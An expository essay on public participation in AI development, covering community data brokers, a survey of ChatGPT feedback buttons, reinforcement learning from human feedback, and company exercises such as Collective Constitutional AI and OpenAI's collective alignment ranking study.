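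The ambassadors did much of what Cooper and Zafiroglu ask of brokers. They warned that contributors could read the translated consent form without understanding it, so the organisers wrote a shorter one. When contributors uploaded pictures they had no right to share, ambassadors and organisers held office hours to explain image licences. Community members asked for and got WhatsApp groups instead of mailing lists, although this meant that the organisers' work extended into their personal time. Community members also suggested questions for the data form that the organisers would not have known to ask, such as which utensils people use, and the team adapted the form to the participants. However, the organisers had decided in advance to make a dataset, and they deleted some submissions because nobody could establish who owned the pictures.

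The main collection campaign took a month, but it drew on trust that had taken years to build. One ambassador had been organising free AI classes in Lagos for more than six years. Another kept posting on social media with disappointing results, then started writing to people individually. The project could not pay contributors, so ambassadors were asking friends and family to work for free, and some worried that this was exploitative. Activist brokers who rely on their friendships with participants will face the same worry. Hall and colleagues based their analysis on the reflections of nine organisers who had also been ambassadors, so it is good evidence of how much work ambassadors did but much weaker evidence that contributors felt well treated.

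Even a devoted broker can only know so many people. Sean, one of the practitioners interviewed by Ajmani and colleagues, was developing AI tools for farmers who feared that new ideas would disrupt their way of working. He brought in agricultural extension workers as mediators and asked the farmers for feedback at every major step. Maddie, who trains models on public datasets, had no one to ask. She wrote articles to inform people whose data she might be using, but this felt "hollow" because she couldn't tell whether those people would ever read them.

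Maddie didn't see how she could get consent from every person in a dataset of that size, although she thought platforms could make it possible. Sabrina, a researcher who also moderates an online community, believed that companies already know how to ask for consent and don't do it because nothing forces them to. If she is right, better brokers won't solve the problem on their own. Cooper later called for structural reform in his 2025 thesis.

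## Feedback loops and participation in chatbots

Cooper and Zafiroglu's 2024 interview study draws on human-computer interaction, participatory design and anthropology. They wrote it at the ANU School of Cybernetics, but it doesn't set out a cybernetic theory. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener set out in a 1948 book. The school's name isn't much of a guide to its members' methods, since it lists an archaeologist, a neuroscientist and a former newspaper photographer among its doctoral supervisors.

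One can still read the study in cybernetic terms, with the feedback loop as the central idea. In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as input and changes what the system does next. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. In the cancer example, a radiologist's complaint about the labelling screen becomes part of a loop only if somebody changes the screen or the model because of it. Cooper and Zafiroglu don't offer this interpretation in the 2024 paper. It also leaves out much of what concerned them, because a working loop doesn't give anyone power, just as a thermostat responds to the room but leaves the choice of temperature to whoever sets the dial.

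### Two meanings of feedback

Cooper and Zafiroglu explicitly used cybernetics in a separate article, *Constraining Participation*, which examined the buttons and text boxes through which ChatGPT users rate its answers. They released a preprint in August 2024, and the *ACM Journal on Responsible Computing* published the article in October 2025.

Cooper and Zafiroglu distinguish two meanings of "feedback". Evaluative feedback, the everyday sense, is a person's judgement of what a system did, such as "this answer is wrong", even if nobody reads it. Cybernetic feedback has to return to the system and affect what it does.

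Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots, combines evaluation with a feedback loop. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and people evaluate them by choosing the better one according to set criteria. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, until it tends to score the preferred answers higher than the rejected ones. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This completes the loop, because people's judgements have changed the system's behaviour.

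The reward model stands in for people, scoring huge numbers of answers that no person ever sees. It can learn only what people could express by choosing between answers. Suppose a rater sees two explanations of a cancer scan and thinks a chatbot shouldn't be explaining scans at all. She can pick the clearer explanation, but her objection won't reach the reward model.

Ordinary users rate a model after a company has released it, so their ratings can only influence later training. OpenAI, for example, combined ChatGPT users' reports of false answers with other data to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. A user's feedback can therefore have an effect, although the user will probably never know.

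When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it said it wanted to hear about harmful outputs and "novel risks", and it ran a competition in which people could describe problems at length and win $500 in credits. Most of the feedback features in the chat window were much simpler. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, feedback gradually narrowed from free-form reports to text boxes to single buttons, as OpenAI settled for data it could easily process. The labelling screen in the cancer example had the same limitation.

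### What the buttons make easy

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76.0% had given an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 62.9% had rated an answer after asking ChatGPT to regenerate it, and 29.0% had written a comment. The comment box appeared only after a thumbs rating, which may partly explain why fewer people used it.

They then analysed the interface using a framework by Jenny Davis, who studies affordances, meaning the actions that an object makes possible, easy or difficult for a particular person. Davis lists six ways in which a design can affect what people do: it can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. These are really choices made by designers, and in ChatGPT they worked as follows:

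| Mechanism | What Cooper and Zafiroglu found in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Request | Checkboxes asked users to judge answers by a developers' standard: helpful, honest and harmless. |
| Demand | People had to use ChatGPT before they could submit feedback through it. |
| Encourage | Quick ratings were the easiest option, and respondents used them most. |
| Discourage | Users gave feedback individually, with no means of discussing it or submitting it as a group. |
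| Refuse | Users could not change their feedback after submitting it. |
| Allow | People could comment elsewhere, and 103 of the 526 had done so, most often on X/Twitter. |

People must use ChatGPT before they can give feedback on it, and this requirement has the most serious consequences for indirect stakeholders. A patient whose doctor relies on a chatbot may never open it, and so has no feedback button to press. Users also can't change their feedback after submitting it, which matters because they may find out only weeks later that a convincing answer was false.

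Of the 152 people who wrote comments, only 17 (11.2%) reported a follow-up message or update from OpenAI, and 15 of those 17 were satisfied with it. Nearly half of the 152 neither agreed nor disagreed that OpenAI had addressed their reasons for writing. This is evidence of a poor relationship with users, but it doesn't show how often feedback changed the model, since OpenAI could use or ignore a comment in training whether or not it replied to the person who wrote it.

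The commenters mostly wanted to contribute to AI development or improve ChatGPT for their own uses. Apart from a miscellaneous category, social or ethical concerns were the least common motive. Cooper and Zafiroglu think the design of the features led people to focus on performance. It may have, but the checkboxes did mention harm, and people may simply care more about getting a correct answer than about telling a company what is wrong with its product. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give similar users a different interface and see whether they raised different concerns.

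Cooper and Zafiroglu also conclude that the system favours frequent users and people with experience of AI, but their survey only modestly supports this. Daily users were more likely to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments, but both associations were weak. Other apparent differences were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Most respondents also didn't feel shut out, and 95.1% of those who had given feedback found it easy. This is consistent with the article's main argument, since an easy form can still leave out the important questions.

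The sample was far from typical, with more than three-quarters of respondents under 35, 63.1% men, and only nine people living in Asia. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited through their own social networks, online forums and a paid survey site, where they screened people by whether they had submitted feedback. The 76.0% therefore can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users click the thumbs, and the true share could be far lower. The answers also depended on people's memories of their own clicks.

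The respondents were early adopters too. National surveys in spring 2023 found that about one in six or seven American adults had ever used ChatGPT. A year later, OpenAI had replaced the empty text box after a thumbs-down with a list of categories, and it sometimes asked users to choose between two answers. The survey can't describe users or feedback buttons in 2026. The points about design are easier to test on a current chatbot, by checking whether users can revise old ratings or join others in a complaint, and whether non-users can comment.

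### Asking the public about the rules

Companies have also asked people what rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, a written statement of principles. In the original version of this method, a model, instead of human raters, compared two answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better. Anthropic acknowledged in *Collective Constitutional AI* that its staff had an "outsized role" in choosing Claude's values because they had written the constitution. In a research paper on the same experiment, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) pointed to growing agreement that developers should not decide alone how language models behave.

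Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed statements they considered unsuitable, kept those that both main opinion groups supported, merged similar ones and rewrote them as principles for training. About half of the ideas in these principles overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

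Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories, including disability, and people who tried both models found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's opinions clearly changed a model in this case, whereas a user who gives a thumbs-down can't know whether it changes one.

Cooper and Zafiroglu accept that such exercises improve on feedback buttons, because people who don't use the product can take part and the company shows how their views enter training. They object that participants still comment only on what a model should say. The company has already decided to build it, and will decide where to sell it and for what purposes. They conclude that the public remain "consumers rather than co-creators".

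Some details of the experiment support them. The moderators removed a statement that AI "should be restricted from those with a criminal record". Whatever its merits, this proposal concerns who may use AI rather than how a model answers. The organisers also admitted only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because participants in earlier trials had been confused and submitted irrelevant statements. This made the exercise easier to run but excluded people who might be affected by AI without following news about it.

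Cooper and Zafiroglu also object to the search for consensus. The opinion groups disagreed about two statements, one that AI should put the common good before individual preferences and one that it should put individual liberty first, so the organisers dropped both. This was reasonable for training, because a single model can't consistently do both. But disagreement about such a basic question may be the most important thing a company could learn from the public. Anthropic did at least publish the rejected statements, so other people can see what the final constitution left out.

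OpenAI's later exercise was closer to a rating button. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model told to apply its Model Spec, the document describing how OpenAI's models should behave. The rankings matched about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Researchers turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

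OpenAI said it asked people because "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It said it kept the final decision because a person ranking one answer isn't thinking about, for example, how somebody could use the same permission for political manipulation on a huge scale. That is a fair point about ranking answers one at a time, but it could equally be a reason to ask the public the larger question. OpenAI itself wrote that future methods should give people more context and time to deliberate, and acknowledged that it had not checked its final proposals with the participants.

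An earlier pilot was a partial exception to the rule that companies ask only about outputs. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans in 2023 which risks from AI concerned them most. The organisers intended the results to inform tests of models and the criteria for releasing them. If a company withheld a model because it failed a test the public had asked for, the public would have influenced more than the wording of answers.

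Anthropic replaced its constitution in January 2026 with a longer explanation of the values it wants Claude to have, which it introduced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). On the page for *Claude's Constitution*, it credits many people "at Anthropic and beyond" and several Claude models. In May 2026 it reported in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that it had talked with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report*.

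These questions are broader than asking which of two answers is better. Asking people what they want from AI at least addresses its purpose, and religious groups have traditions and institutions that an isolated user lacks. Cooper and Zafiroglu had asked companies to involve groups and institutions, so this partly does what they asked. But they also wanted people to have influence over development, and a company can hold many sincere conversations without giving anyone outside it the right to decide, which Arnstein would have called consultation.

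### Building something that lasts

Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies and the public to discuss what language models are for and where people should use them. They argue that this requires infrastructuring, a term from participatory design for the ongoing work of building and maintaining the social, technical and institutional means for groups to take part.

Suppose nurses at several hospitals notice that a chatbot leaves allergies out of its summaries of patients' notes. Each nurse could click thumbs-down, but to act together they would need a way to find one another, permission to test the system, and somebody at the company who has to answer them. They would also need money to continue after the first problem is fixed, because the next version of the model may bring new ones. Participatory designers call a group that forms around a shared problem a "public". The nurses would choose the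 problem themselves, whereas OpenAI chose it for the people who filled in its form.

Even well-organised nurses would struggle to influence a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt for many purposes. Harini Suresh and colleagues argued in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024) that affected communities can't meaningfully shape a model intended to work for everyone. They proposed organising participation around a domain instead, such as clinical care or journalism. People in that domain would develop shared technical resources, norms and ways of governing AI, which individual projects could use. For example, hospitals could jointly maintain a test for missing allergies and agree not to buy a chatbot that fails it.

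This partly answers the argument by Sloane and colleagues that participation has to start again in each place, at new expense. Hospitals have enough in common to share a test, although a rural clinic may still need something different from a large cancer centre. Cooper and Zafiroglu suggest workshops in education, healthcare and journalism to work out what each domain needs. They admit it will be hard to stay relevant to each place, turn what people say into something developers can use, and find lasting funding.

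A domain's power over the underlying model would also be limited. Sharvari Bondre, in an article for the Technical University of Munich, cites Suresh and colleagues' warnings that a model adapted by a community can inherit biases from the original, and that the companies that make foundation models have little incentive to share control. The hospitals would probably have the most power as customers, because they could threaten to cancel a contract, an option that a group of patients or unpaid carers would not have.

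Discussion within a domain can also reveal that the problem isn't technical. Bondre describes research on job placement services in Danish municipalities, where data scientists assumed they would build algorithms to profile individual jobseekers. The caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions in how the service was organised. If the data scientists had asked the caseworkers only to rate the algorithm's predictions, these contradictions might not have come up.

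### When participation becomes a procedure

In his 2025 thesis, Cooper combined the interviews and the ChatGPT survey with a review of earlier participatory research and a study of three events in which ChatGPT had disruptive effects on society. He draws on these studies to argue that participation turns from relational to procedural as a system grows. A company with millions of users gives them all the same form, then counts their answers or trains on them.

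Scale is probably only part of the explanation. The community projects and ChatGPT also differ in who pays for them and what they are for, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of scale. Small projects can be procedural too, and the interviews showed that brokers reduced long conversations to labels. But a small project can choose to work differently, whereas it is hard to see how a company could have a personal relationship with every chatbot user.

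Cooper therefore proposes different remedies for the two. For projects with a particular community, he wants new funding models, measures of success and publication formats that value relationships and local knowledge as much as technical contributions. For instance, a funder could pay for the two years after a tool is finished, and a conference could accept a paper about maintaining a partnership even if its algorithm was ordinary. These reforms would help the brokers who got little credit for their work with participants. They are also more realistic than asking brokers alone to change, because they would not require every broker to be unusually dedicated.

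For large systems, Cooper wants what he calls "productive contestation", in which people organise around a shared concern and challenge the outputs of language models, as well as how companies develop them and where they are used. This differs from a public vote on rules because the people involved choose the question and don't have to reach a consensus with everybody else. It also differs from complaining on Reddit, where users can discuss ChatGPT at length but have no clear way to influence its development.

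People who contest a system still need a way to make the company respond, and the law may not help much. Bondre reports that the European Union's AI Act contains few requirements for participation, and none in its main provisions on managing risk and assessing effects on people's rights. Without such requirements, organised groups have to rely on publicity, purchasing power or a refusal to cooperate. Teachers who each give a marking tool a thumbs-down give the company data, but as members of a union they can refuse to use the tool until the company changes it. Their pupils, whose work the tool marks, would still need someone to speak for them.
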